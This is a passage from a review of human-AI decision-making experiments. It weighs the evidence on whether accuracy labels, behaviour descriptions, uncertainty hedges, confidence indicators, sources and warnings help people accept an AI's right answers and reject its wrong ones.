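The 30 people who saw both ratings also had only one good system among the ten, and could identify it with certainty. They got about three more answers right per ten decisions than people who saw only names. The system was right 90% of the time, but they delegated only 58% of their decisions and so lost the equivalent of about five right answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain this. Overconfidence would fit the game-show experiment,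 where people with the best adviser also relied on it too little.

### Accuracy stated for each kind of case

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, proposed and tested something closer to a label for each kind of task. Their *behavior descriptions* are short statements of how an AI performs on a particular group of cases. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, sorted satellite images into ten classes or identified birds from ten species.

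The researchers recruited 225 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and assigned 25 to each version of each task. One version had no AI. In another, participants saw an AI's answer for every case and read at the start that the AI was 90% accurate. The third version added, for 10 of the 30 cases, a description of how the AI performs on that type of case. For reviews, the description was a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". For images, it could be a statement that the model confuses two classes 80% of the time.

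The AI's answers were scripted so that everyone saw the same number of errors. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 unmarked cases. The 10 marked cases came from two groups in which it did much worse.

| Task | Marked cases on which the AI was right 2 times in 5 | Marked cases on which the AI was right 1 time in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks |
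| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

Across all 30 cases, people who had the AI and the descriptions did better than people without AI at judging reviews and birds, but no differently on satellite images. The gain was about 14 percentage points for reviews, from 56%, and about 8 points for birds. (These are midpoints of the reported ranges, 6 to 22 points and 0 to 16.) In the bird task, but not the review task, people with the descriptions were also more accurate than the AI, which got 22 of the 30 cases right (73%).

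These comparisons measure the benefit of the AI and the descriptions together. The benefit of the descriptions alone is the difference between people who had the AI with descriptions and people who had it without them. That difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant for any task. The descriptions may still have helped, because the study could easily have missed a benefit of 5 points. Each group had little more than 20 people after exclusions, and the width of the reported ranges implies that a difference of less than about 8 points would not have been significant.

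The marked and unmarked cases tell different stories:

| Cases | Hotel reviews | Satellite images | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 unmarked cases, AI with descriptions compared with no AI | About 20 points better | About 5 points better | Better |
| 20 unmarked cases, AI without descriptions compared with no AI | About 13 points better | About 4 points better | Better |
| 10 marked cases, AI with descriptions compared with AI alone | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | Better on woodpeckers, no reliable difference on wrens |

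On the marked cases, the descriptions made a reliable difference in one group out of six, the woodpeckers. There, people who had the AI without a description did worse than people who had no AI, because they accepted wrong answers that they could have corrected. People who also had the description did better than those who had the AI alone. One positive result in six comparisons could be luck, but this one (p = 0.002 for the difference among the three versions) remains significant after correcting for the six comparisons.

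Cabrera and colleagues had expected the benefit to come from corrections like these, but they found a more consistent effect on the unmarked cases, where people with descriptions seemed to rely on the AI more. They suggest that when errors belong to a few predictable groups, the AI looks more dependable everywhere else. This would support disclosure by domain, since a label could lower reliance in the weak domain and raise it in the strong ones, rather than make people distrust the AI in all of them. It would contrast with the crop experiment in the previous section, where people who saw an AI's errors on one crop relied on it less for another.

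The evidence for this effect is suggestive at best. In the review task, the descriptions seem to have raised accuracy on unmarked cases by about 7 percentage points, or between one and two more right answers out of 20. In the satellite task, they raised it by about 1 point. In the bird task, Cabrera and colleagues report no significant difference on unmarked cases between people with and without the descriptions.

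The study's design may also have exaggerated the difference between people who were given descriptions and those who weren't, because participants expected an AI that was 90% accurate and got one that was 73% accurate. Cabrera and colleagues argue that this shouldn't affect the comparison because the gap was the same for both versions of the AI, and they cite Yin and colleagues' finding that agreement with a model falls only a little when its observed accuracy is lower. But only the people with descriptions had an explanation for the gap. The others may have noticed more errors than they expected and concluded that the AI was worse than promised on every kind of case.

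As in several experiments described earlier, none of this showed up in trust ratings. People with and without descriptions gave similar answers when asked how much they trusted the AI, how helpful it was and whether they would use it again.

The descriptions also took time to work in the review task. People with and without them started at about the same level, and those with them improved by about 0.6 percentage points per case, or about 18 points over the session. In the satellite and bird tasks, people with descriptions were ahead from the start, apparently because they didn't have to discover the AI's weak points themselves. These comparisons were exploratory, but they suggest that a label's effect on a user's first few questions may differ from its effect after a month.

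### Why a label may not produce a better answer

The satellite task shows one way a correct label can fail to help. Without AI, people classified about 90% of the images correctly, compared with 73% for the AI. People could recognise a golf course, so they didn't need a warning to overrule the AI when it called one a meadow. They were already avoiding most of the errors that the label could have prevented.

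In the review task people had the opposite problem, because it is very hard for a layperson to tell genuine reviews from fake ones. Without AI, participants were right 56% of the time, little better than chance. When they read that the AI was usually wrong about reviews like the one on the screen, they still couldn't judge the review themselves. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that the descriptions weren't "actionable" enough in this task, meaning they didn't make clear whether to override the AI.

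That is surprising in one respect, because a review has only two possible verdicts. The AI was right on 20% of the reviews with many exclamation marks and 40% of the short ones, so the opposite verdict was right on 80% and 60% of them. A person who accepted the AI's verdict on every unmarked review and reversed it on every marked one would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%, without reading any of the reviews, whereas participants with the descriptions got about 70%.

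Participants may have read the figure as a reason for caution, as most people probably would, rather than as evidence for the opposite answer. A statement that the AI confuses red-bellied with red-headed woodpeckers is easier to use because it names the likely alternative. Participants could also tell these birds apart on their own, so they only needed a reason to rely on what they saw.

The three tasks suggest that a label for a weak domain helps most when people would otherwise accept the AI's errors, can work out or look up a better answer, and are prompted by the label to do so. Only the woodpecker task met all three conditions. The satellite image task did not meet the first, and the review task did not meet the second.

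The woman who asks about her deposit is more like the people judging reviews. She can't tell a wrong claim about tenancy law from a right one, and she has no simple opposite answer to choose instead. If the assistant says that her landlord has 30 days to return the money, she can't work out from a label of "right on 60% of legal questions" whether the true limit is 14, 21 or 60 days. She can only use the label by finding another source, so its value depends largely on whether she can find a better one.

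### Teaching people the limits in advance

Designers can also describe a system's weaknesses before people start using it. This avoids interrupting every answer, but users have to remember the weaknesses and recognise when they apply.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested five introductions to an AI that looks for skin cancer. (XAI stands for explainable AI, which partly shows how it reaches an answer.) The 418 participants, chosen to represent the British public, each looked at 15 images. Beside each image they saw a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the areas of the image that influenced the prediction.

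One group had an introduction without examples. Three others each saw two predictions, either both confident, both unconfident or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can change the AI's prediction a great deal, even though the skin is the same.

For each image, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and six measures of the AI's actual performance, including its overall accuracy and its accuracy on the 15 images the participant had seen.

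Only the introduction that mentioned the limitation changed calibration on individual images, and not in every analysis. Compared with the group that saw no examples, it significantly changed how closely trust ratings matched three of the six performance measures and how closely accuracy estimates matched four of them. It had no lasting effect on scores on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers adjusted for existing differences between the groups. It also did not clearly outperform the introductions with examples. Ventura and colleagues call the effect reliable in their abstract but inconsistent in their discussion, where they say their hypothesis was only partly confirmed.

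They also conclude that the images people happened to see mattered more than the introduction. They had sorted the images into five sets, and the AI did better on some sets than on others. The set accounted for 31% of the variation in calibration when they measured it with each image's combined trust and trustworthiness ratings, and 33% when they used the accuracy estimates for each image. The introduction added about 3%.

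Much of that gap may come from how they measured calibration. If everyone rated every prediction at 70, they would be perfectly calibrated on a set where the AI is right 70% of the time and 20 points off on a set where it is right 50% of the time. The set would then explain all the variation in calibration, even though it hadn't affected anyone's ratings. The ratings themselves are a better guide to the effects of the set and the introduction. The set accounted for 6% to 7% of the variation in ratings and the introduction for a further 5%, so the two had effects of similar size.

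Participants' calibration didn't improve with practice over the 15 images, but they never learned which predictions were right. The experiment measured only ratings, so it can't show whether the people who knew about the limitation would have rejected more wrong predictions or kept more right ones.

He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) measured reliance in *To Err Is AI!*. Their 234 participants judged hotel reviews in two batches of ten, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on eight of the ten. Between the batches, three of the four groups did a "debugging" exercise on eight more reviews. They corrected the words the AI had highlighted as evidence, said whether its verdict was right and then learned the answer. One group saw the AI's errors first, one saw them last and one saw them in random order. The fourth group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

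The researchers hoped the exercise would teach people when to rely on the AI. The table shows the results before and after the exercise, using Schemmer's two measures from the first section.

| | All who did the exercise | Those who saw errors first |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice when wrong (RAIR) | 38% → 30% | 43% → 29% |
| Held firm against wrong advice when right (RSR) | 64% → 61% | 59% → 61% |
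| Final accuracy | 67% → 63% | 68% → 63% |

After the exercise, people relied less on good advice and were no better at resisting bad advice. This pattern fits blanket distrust, and it looks worst among those who saw the errors first. He and colleagues warn designers against giving users a bad first impression of a system.

Their data don't fully support that warning. The order of the errors made no statistically significant difference, and the changes in reliance didn't differ reliably among the four groups, including the untrained one. Some of the decline could therefore be due to fatigue, as sessions averaged 51 minutes.

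The training may also have misled participants about how often the AI was wrong. It was wrong on half of the training reviews but only a fifth of the others, so anyone who took the training as a fair sample would have concluded that the AI did no better than chance. Participants already underestimated it, guessing that it had been right on about six reviews out of ten when the true number was eight, and their estimates hardly changed. Nobody told them the true figure. Training that focuses on striking failures probably needs to include the AI's overall accuracy, so that people can see how rare the failures are.

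In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag propose a different kind of training. As Cabrera and colleagues describe it, the method looks for clusters of similar cases around a model's failures and uses examples from those clusters to teach people how the model behaves. Developers can write behavior descriptions only for weaknesses they have noticed and can put into words, but training with examples can also cover weaknesses that nobody has named. The drawback is that users must judge for themselves whether a new case resembles the examples, which they don't have to do when the answer comes with a label.

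### From classifiers to a general assistant

None of these experiments gave a general-purpose chatbot a reliability label for each subject. The adviser in the game-show experiment ran on a language model, but participants saw only which contestant it had picked. The other experiments used classifiers or simulated systems that chose from a short list of answers. The results may not carry over to a chatbot that answers in several paragraphs.

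Fluent reasons could weaken a label's effect, because a persuasive explanation is more vivid to the reader than a 40% error rate. They could also strengthen it, because a cautious reader can look up a statute named in a legal answer, whereas a bare verdict of "fake" gives them nothing to check.

The marked and unmarked cases in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment also belonged to the same task. People relied on the AI more for ordinary reviews after reading about its trouble with short ones, but a poor grade for law might still reduce reliance on it for code, especially as beliefs about an assistant carry over from one task to the next. Erlei and colleagues used three quite different tasks, but participants could use the accuracy figures only to choose among ten systems for a single decision, not to compare one system's accuracy on different tasks.

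Frequency is another difference. Cabrera and colleagues deliberately showed their descriptions in only a third of the cases, citing research on alert fatigue, in which people who see messages continually begin to ignore them. An assistant that printed a grade under every answer would face this problem. Although the grade would vary by subject, someone who asked ten legal questions in a row would see the same line ten times.

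Experts may respond differently too. Nearly everyone in these studies was a layperson working for a small payment, and Cabrera and colleagues point out that doctors or lawyers may notice errors more often and depend less on descriptions. A tenancy lawyer who saw a low grade for legal questions could check the assistant's answer against what she knows, while a tenant would need a lawyer's help to check it.

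## Do expressions of uncertainty help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

People respond to expressions of uncertainty, and in one careful experiment they accepted fewer wrong answers while still accepting most of the right ones. But how strongly they respond varies widely from task to task and seems to depend little on whether the expressed uncertainty is justified.

Expressions of uncertainty, unlike domain labels, can help people tell right answers from wrong ones within a domain, but only if the assistant expresses doubt more often when it is wrong.

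Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this. An assistant that is right on 60% of legal questions, and says it is 60% sure of every legal answer, is perfectly calibrated and no more useful than a label. Its confidence must also be higher on right answers than on wrong ones, a property called discrimination. (Real systems have some of it: *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average score of 0.79 for one method, where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect.)

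The benefit also depends on how people react. Suppose they follow a share *f*₁ of the answers given with confidence and a smaller share *f*₂ of the answers given with doubt. Write *d*ᵥ for the share of wrong answers on which the assistant expresses doubt and *d*ᵣ for the share of right ones. Then

$$\text{share of right answers accepted} - \text{share of wrong answers accepted} = (d_v - d_r)(f_1 - f_2)$$

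If either bracket is zero, the expressions don't make people selective. Suppose the assistant from the first section, which gets 60 of 100 legal questions right, expresses doubt on 30 of its 40 wrong answers and 15 of its 60 right ones. If people follow 90% of the confident answers and 50% of the doubtful ones, they accept 48 right answers (80%) and 24 wrong ones (60%). The difference is 20 percentage points, or 0.5 × 0.4.

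With these uncertainty expressions, the layperson in the earlier example would get about 59 answers right, compared with 58 with no disclosure and 50 with the domain label. The gain over no disclosure is small even though the signal is fairly good, because a third of the doubtful answers are right and her own guesses are right only slightly more often.

The formula assumes that people react only to the expression of doubt. If doubt prompts them to check the answer, they can become better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, even when the assistant's doubt is misplaced.

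### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested what happens when an AI system expresses uncertainty in words. Their 404 American participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional search engine called "AI system A". The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and chose the questions so that four answers were right and four wrong.

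One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's answers unchanged. For the other two groups, half the answers began with a hedge. One of these groups saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge carried no information about whether an answer was right.

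| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer same as the AI's | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Final answer right | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges ("I'm not sure") reliably reduced participants' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy compared with unhedged answers. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear") had smaller effects that could be due to chance. The two wordings did not differ reliably from each other in agreement or accuracy, so the experiment is weak evidence that first-person hedges work better. The clearest difference was that participants were less willing to use the system when it hedged in the first person.

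The gain in accuracy may only reflect that participants ignored the AI more often. The AI did no better than chance, while people without it were right 74% of the time, so ignoring it for any reason would have helped. To find out whether the hedges made people selective about which answers they accepted, Kim and colleagues separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The next table restates their results as the share of the AI's answers that participants accepted. For people without the AI, it gives the share of questions on which they reached the same answer as the AI on their own.

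| | AI's right answers accepted | AI's wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 35% |
| AI without hedges | 89% | 67% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92% | 56% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89% | 48% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83% | 52% |

In the first-person group, a hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about 8 percentage points and acceptance of right ones by 3. In the impersonal group, the drops were 15 and 12 points, which is much closer to distrusting right and wrong answers alike. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of fewer than 100 people per group, so the difference between the wordings may not replicate. The first-person group also accepted fewer wrong answers when there was no hedge (56%, compared with 67% among people who never saw a hedge). This is why the first-person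 wording had the larger effect overall, even though the gap between hedged and unhedged answers was smaller.

Because the hedges were random, any selectivity in which answers people trusted must have come from what they did after reading the hedges, most likely checking the answers. In the first-person group, participants said they had relied on their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Thirteen people across the two hedging groups wrote that the system's uncertainty had led them to search for themselves.

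Participants still overrelied on the AI, accepting about half of its wrong answers even when it expressed uncertainty. This was partly because they used the AI in place of their own research, and they did only a little more research when it hedged. People without the AI based 93% of their answers on an internet search, compared with 19% for people who saw unhedged AI answers.

Hedges might help people more if they were placed accurately. With a first-person hedge on every wrong answer and on none of the right ones, people would have accepted 92% of right answers but still 48% of wrong ones, compared with 89% and 67% without any hedges. This assumes that they would have reacted to each hedge as they did in the experiment.

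### When people can't check the answer

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues used a task in which people could rely less on their own ability. The 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. In a pilot study, people without help had been right only about 26% of the time. Participants first answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles.

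The AI's confidence label matched its answer on eight puzzles, where it was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven others it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, and on five it expressed medium confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice when the label matched, but by only 2 points when it didn't.

The researchers also scored two kinds of mistake. A score below 1 means participants made the better choice more often than the worse one, and a score above 1 means the opposite.

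| Confidence label | Gave up a right answer for wrong advice | Kept a wrong answer despite right advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

Low-confidence labels did the most harm when the advice was right. People who had solved a puzzle wrongly usually accepted right advice when it was labeled "high" confidence and usually rejected it when it was labeled "low". But in the medical experiment, hedging a right answer did little harm, perhaps because people can look up a medical fact, whereas someone stuck on a logic puzzle has little besides the label to judge the advice by.

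Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the AI's confidence didn't match its accuracy, because participants also found mismatched advice slightly less useful. But people could have produced the main results just by following confident advice and ignoring hesitant advice. Among wrong answers, the "mismatched" and "high confidence" cases are the same, so both have a score of 0.46.

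The comparison is also weak because every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so some of the difference between 20 points and 2 could come from the puzzles. Differences between the puzzles may also explain why people resisted wrong advice slightly better with a "medium" label than with a "low" one.

### What readers infer from confident prose

In both experiments the researchers decided where the system would express doubt. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) instead compared people's beliefs with a model's confidence.

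A language model gives each possible answer a probability before it produces one, but users don't usually see these probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues recorded them for multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, and used a related method for trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. Across the experiments, 301 people read the questions with the models' explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

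The researchers looked for two gaps between the model's confidence and readers' confidence. The *calibration gap* is the difference in how closely each matches the model's accuracy. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps appeared when readers saw the models' ordinary explanations, and readers overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

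Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that opened by expressing low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. So the models already have at least some of the information people need, but their default explanations don't convey it.

This is the most direct evidence that words can convey a model's real confidence to a reader. But the participants only estimated probabilities, and a person who lowers her estimate from 90% to 70% may still follow the advice. The models are also old. Newer ones may hedge differently by default, but readers still can't see the probabilities behind an answer.

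### Words, percentages and marks

Phrases such as "very confident" are easy to read but vague, and people differ considerably in what they take them to mean. A percentage looks more exact, but people also disagree about whether a given number is high. Fregosi and colleagues note that some studies treat 75% as high confidence and others treat it as medium.

Readers also disagree about what a confidence percentage measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight young Americans who used AI chatbots at least weekly. Most preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence". But some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't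 need to. Several switched between meanings during the same interview.

These misunderstandings matter for reliance because someone who reads "85% confident" as "already verified" has less reason to check an important answer than someone who reads it as a 15% chance of error.

Neither a phrase nor a percentage shows which part of a long answer is doubtful. If an assistant writes five paragraphs about tenancy law and adds "70% confident", the tenant can't tell whether the deadline or the name of the statute is in doubt. Marks on individual words or passages can show this, but they don't necessarily make people more selective about which answers they accept. Warren and colleagues cite *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, in which highlighting the uncertain parts of answers reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

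Marking doubtful text may be more useful if the mark comes with a reason. For *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first asked 12 people to highlight whatever seemed doubtful in long AI-written texts. The participants highlighted single words and whole passages, and sometimes a conflict between two sentences, which a score for each word would miss. The researchers then built a tool that ranks doubtful passages, explains the concern about each and suggests what to do next. In a test, 18 people checked text more efficiently with the tool than with plain confidence cues, and found the work less demanding. But they had been assigned to check the text, so the test doesn't show whether ordinary readers would do so on their own.

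### The same signals in gardening, mathematics and medicine

Warren and colleagues also ran the largest comparison of uncertainty expressions across domains. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health advice, and 77% said the same of legal matters. The figures were 59% for everyday information and 42% for games and entertainment. If people pay most attention to expressions of uncertainty where they say they want them most, these should have their largest effect in medicine.

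The experiment tested this with 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about how to care for a snake plant, how fast a pushed block accelerates, or what dose of the blood-pressure drug labetalol to take. Half the versions gave a wrong answer. The wrong gardening answer recommended watering the plant every day, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

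There were five indicators and a control version with none:

- a "high confidence" or "low confidence" label under the answer
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing that the answer had sources
- source icons with wording that expressed high or low confidence

Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. The table covers those who saw one of the four indicators that had a high and a low version.

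| Comparison | Average accuracy rating |
|---|---|
| High confidence / low confidence | 3.77 / 3.62 |
| Right answer / wrong answer | 3.77 / 3.62 |
| Gardening / mathematics / medicine | 3.73 / 3.75 / 3.60 |

A statement of confidence moved the ratings by 0.15 points, about as much as whether the answer was right. High confidence raised the ratings of wrong answers about as much as those of right ones, with no significant interaction between confidence and correctness. Participants' own knowledge did not noticeably protect them from misplaced confidence.

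The effect of stated confidence on accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between topics either, although Warren and colleagues write in their discussion that the indicators seemed weaker for medicine. People rated medical answers lower whichever indicator they saw. This weakly suggests that people are more cautious about medical questions, but it doesn't show that they used the indicators more carefully there.

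Even the difference between topics is uncertain, because each domain had only one question. Only the medical answers ended with advice to consult a healthcare professional, and that advice alone could have lowered their ratings.

In the experiment, the gap between high and low confidence did not vary measurably across words, percentages and marks. Average trust was lowest for percentages, although most of the interviewees had preferred them. Lower average trust isn't necessarily a fault, since an indicator should lower trust in doubtful answers.

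After participants gave their first ratings and learned whether the answer was right, the indicators no longer affected trust, and correctness mattered far more than anything else. On average, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Warren and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer cautious signals, partly because trust fell further after high confidence than after low. Some of that extra fall may simply be because people who had seen high confidence started with more trust to lose.

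The main limits come from the design. Participants judged a single screenshot and had nothing to decide, so they had little reason to study the indicator. They also couldn't check a source or follow the advice. A 0.15-point difference in ratings might correspond to a large change in behaviour or none. The researchers assigned high and low confidence independently of whether the answer was right. This let them separate the effect of confidence from that of correctness, but the experiment therefore could not show whether an informative signal helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

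### Sources and contradictions as signals

People can also find reasons for doubt in the answer itself. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a second experiment by an overlapping team. The researchers gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer included an explanation and whether it included links to real, mostly accurate sources.

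| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Participants who saw only an answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation increased acceptance of both. Sources were the only addition in the table that increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the improvement on wrong answers.

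Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When participants did click, they gave the right answer to 37% of the questions Theta got wrong, compared with 24% when they had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful. Some of those who didn't click may have learned enough from the web addresses, or grown suspicious of answers that had no sources.

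The second clue was self-contradiction, which appeared in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones.

In this experiment, a contradiction was a better sign of error than the random hedges in the medical study, because it appeared only in wrong answers. But only a quarter of the wrong explanations contained one, so the 14-point fall in acceptance averages out to about 3 points across all wrong explanations. The contradictory explanations also came from three questions, so some of the fall could reflect how believable those answers were.

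A striking number of people accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved, though anyone could have checked it by dividing 213 by 430 without leaving the page. Acting on an expression of uncertainty takes more effort, because it gives the reader a reason to check the answer but not the evidence that would show whether it is right.

### How strongly people should respond

The rule of following the AI only where it is more accurate than oneself gives a standard for judging how much people respond to its stated confidence. If the AI's percentages are accurate, a layperson who is right 40% of the time alone should accept an answer marked "85%" and look elsewhere when it is marked "30%". Being only slightly less willing to accept the second answer would be too small a response.

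Most of the responses measured so far are much weaker. In the screenshot experiment, the percentages for high and low confidence were 55 points apart, but accuracy ratings differed by an average of 0.15 on a scale with a range of 4, or about 4 points out of 100. This comparison is crude, because only one of the four indicators used percentages and an accuracy rating isn't a probability. In the medical experiment, a hedge reduced agreement with the AI by 6 percentage points in the first-person group and 14 in the impersonal group.

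The researchers assigned these hedges without regard to correctness, so participants lost no useful information by responding weakly to them. But that's unlikely to be why they held back, since they got no feedback during the medical questions that would have shown the hedges were random.

The results for the logic puzzles were the opposite. The label was only slightly informative, since it was accurate on eight puzzles and misleading on seven. Yet changing it from "high" to "low" was enough to make most people reject correct advice. Together, the experiments suggest that people respond to the signal in the expected direction, but not in proportion to how informative it is. How much they respond probably depends more on the task and on their alternatives.

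None of these experiments varied the uncertainty a system expressed according to its true accuracy in each domain. The experiments with medical questions and logic puzzles each covered one kind of task. Warren and colleagues included three domains but gave each the same mixture of high and low confidence. Steyvers and colleagues came closest, using real model confidence on multiple-choice questions from ten subjects. But they chose the questions so that the spread of confidence was similar in every subject, which removed much of the difference between strong and weak domains that disclosure is supposed to reveal.

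That difference could help a user even without a label. If an assistant expressed doubt on 5 of every 100 coding answers and 40 of every 100 legal ones, the woman with the spreadsheet might eventually notice that it was less sure about law. To test this, researchers would need to have people use one assistant for both kinds of question, make its expressions of doubt match the model's own confidence, and count how many right and wrong answers people accept in each domain.

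## Do warnings work when a system answers outside its tested competence?

Warnings often make people accept fewer wrong answers, but there is little evidence that they help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers have mostly tested warnings that appear on every answer, including answers to questions the system handles well. Warnings that appear only on unusual cases look more promising, though the evidence comes mainly from one set of experiments with numerical predictions.

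Expressions of uncertainty can't always warn users that a system is answering outside its tested competence. The system may express high confidence in a wrong answer when a question is unlike any in its tests.

### Four kinds of warning

Warnings differ in how precisely they specify when the user should be careful. Suppose the woman's question about her deposit is unusual because her landlord sold the flat while she was living in it. The table lists warnings from least to most precise.

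| Warning | What she might read | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed disclaimer | "This assistant can make mistakes", under every answer | Be more careful in general |
| Notice for a whole domain | "Nobody has tested this assistant on tenancy law", on all such answers | Go on using it for code and take tenancy questions elsewhere |
| Alert for an unusual case | "This question is unlike those in the assistant's tests", on this answer only | Check this answer and go on using the assistant for ordinary tenancy questions |
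| Refusal or referral | "I can't answer this, but a tenants' advice service can" | Go elsewhere, without a wrong answer to mislead her |

Designers need to know more about a system to give a more precise warning. Anyone can add a disclaimer, but a domain notice requires a record of which subjects the system has been tested on. An alert requires a way to detect unusual questions, which is a hard technical problem. A refusal requires both that detection and a judgment that the user is better off without an answer.

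A domain notice or an alert also gives users less information than a reliability label. With a label such as "right on 60% of legal questions", users can compare the assistant's accuracy with their own or a lawyer's. A warning that nobody has tested the assistant on questions like theirs gives them no figure to compare. The answer may well be correct, so users who reject every answer with such a warning will lose some correct ones.

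### A disclaimer on logic questions and jars of beans

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson compared a fixed disclaimer with two other measures. They recruited 400 Americans online and gave each of them two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The questions require no knowledge of law. Participants also estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two glass jars from photographs.

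They answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again, with a small bonus for right answers at both stages. The researchers had prepared good and bad advice for each question and assigned it at random. There were four versions:

- **Control:** a recommendation with a short explanation.
- **Disclaimer:** the same text, plus a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information".
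- **Uncertainty highlighting:** the same text, with red on words to which the model had given a probability below about 37%, and pink on those below about 61%.
- **Implicit answer:** the reasoning without its conclusion. Participants had to work out which LSAT option it supported, or do the last step of the calculation themselves.

For the jars, the researchers counted advice as good if it was closer to the truth than the participant's first guess. They measured how far people moved towards it:

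$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who first guesses 300, reads advice of 500 and settles on 450 gives the advice a weight of 0.75. The next table shows the share of right advice and the share of wrong advice that people accepted when it differed from their first answer. For the jars, it uses two definitions of acceptance: a weight above 0.5 and a weight above 0.99.

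| | LSAT, right / wrong advice | Jars, moved more than halfway, right / wrong | Jars, adopted almost completely, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66% / 56% | 80% / 61% | 47% / 32% |
| Disclaimer | 71% / 44% | 74% / 53% | 39% / 21% |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 52% / 38% | 80% / 58% | 30% / 23% |
| Implicit answer | 58% / 37% | 45% / 45% | 34% / 33% |

On the LSAT questions, all three measures reduced acceptance of wrong advice. Highlighting reduced it by 18 percentage points, but also reduced acceptance of right advice by 14 points. The implicit answer reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 19 points and of right advice by 8. The drops for right advice could be due to chance, but neither measure reliably made people more selective.

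The disclaimer did better, widening the gap between acceptance of right and wrong advice from 10 points to 27. It was the only measure that significantly raised the ratio between the two acceptance rates (p = 0.04). Bo, Wan and Anderson say it reduced both overreliance and underreliance. The reduction in underreliance is doubtful, because the rise in acceptance of right advice from 66% to 71% could easily be chance (p = 0.2).

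The improvement in the ratio is also weak evidence. The researchers compared three measures with the control group and did not correct for the number of tests, so even if none of the measures had any effect on the LSAT questions, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be up to 12%. Final accuracy on the LSAT questions didn't differ measurably between the groups.

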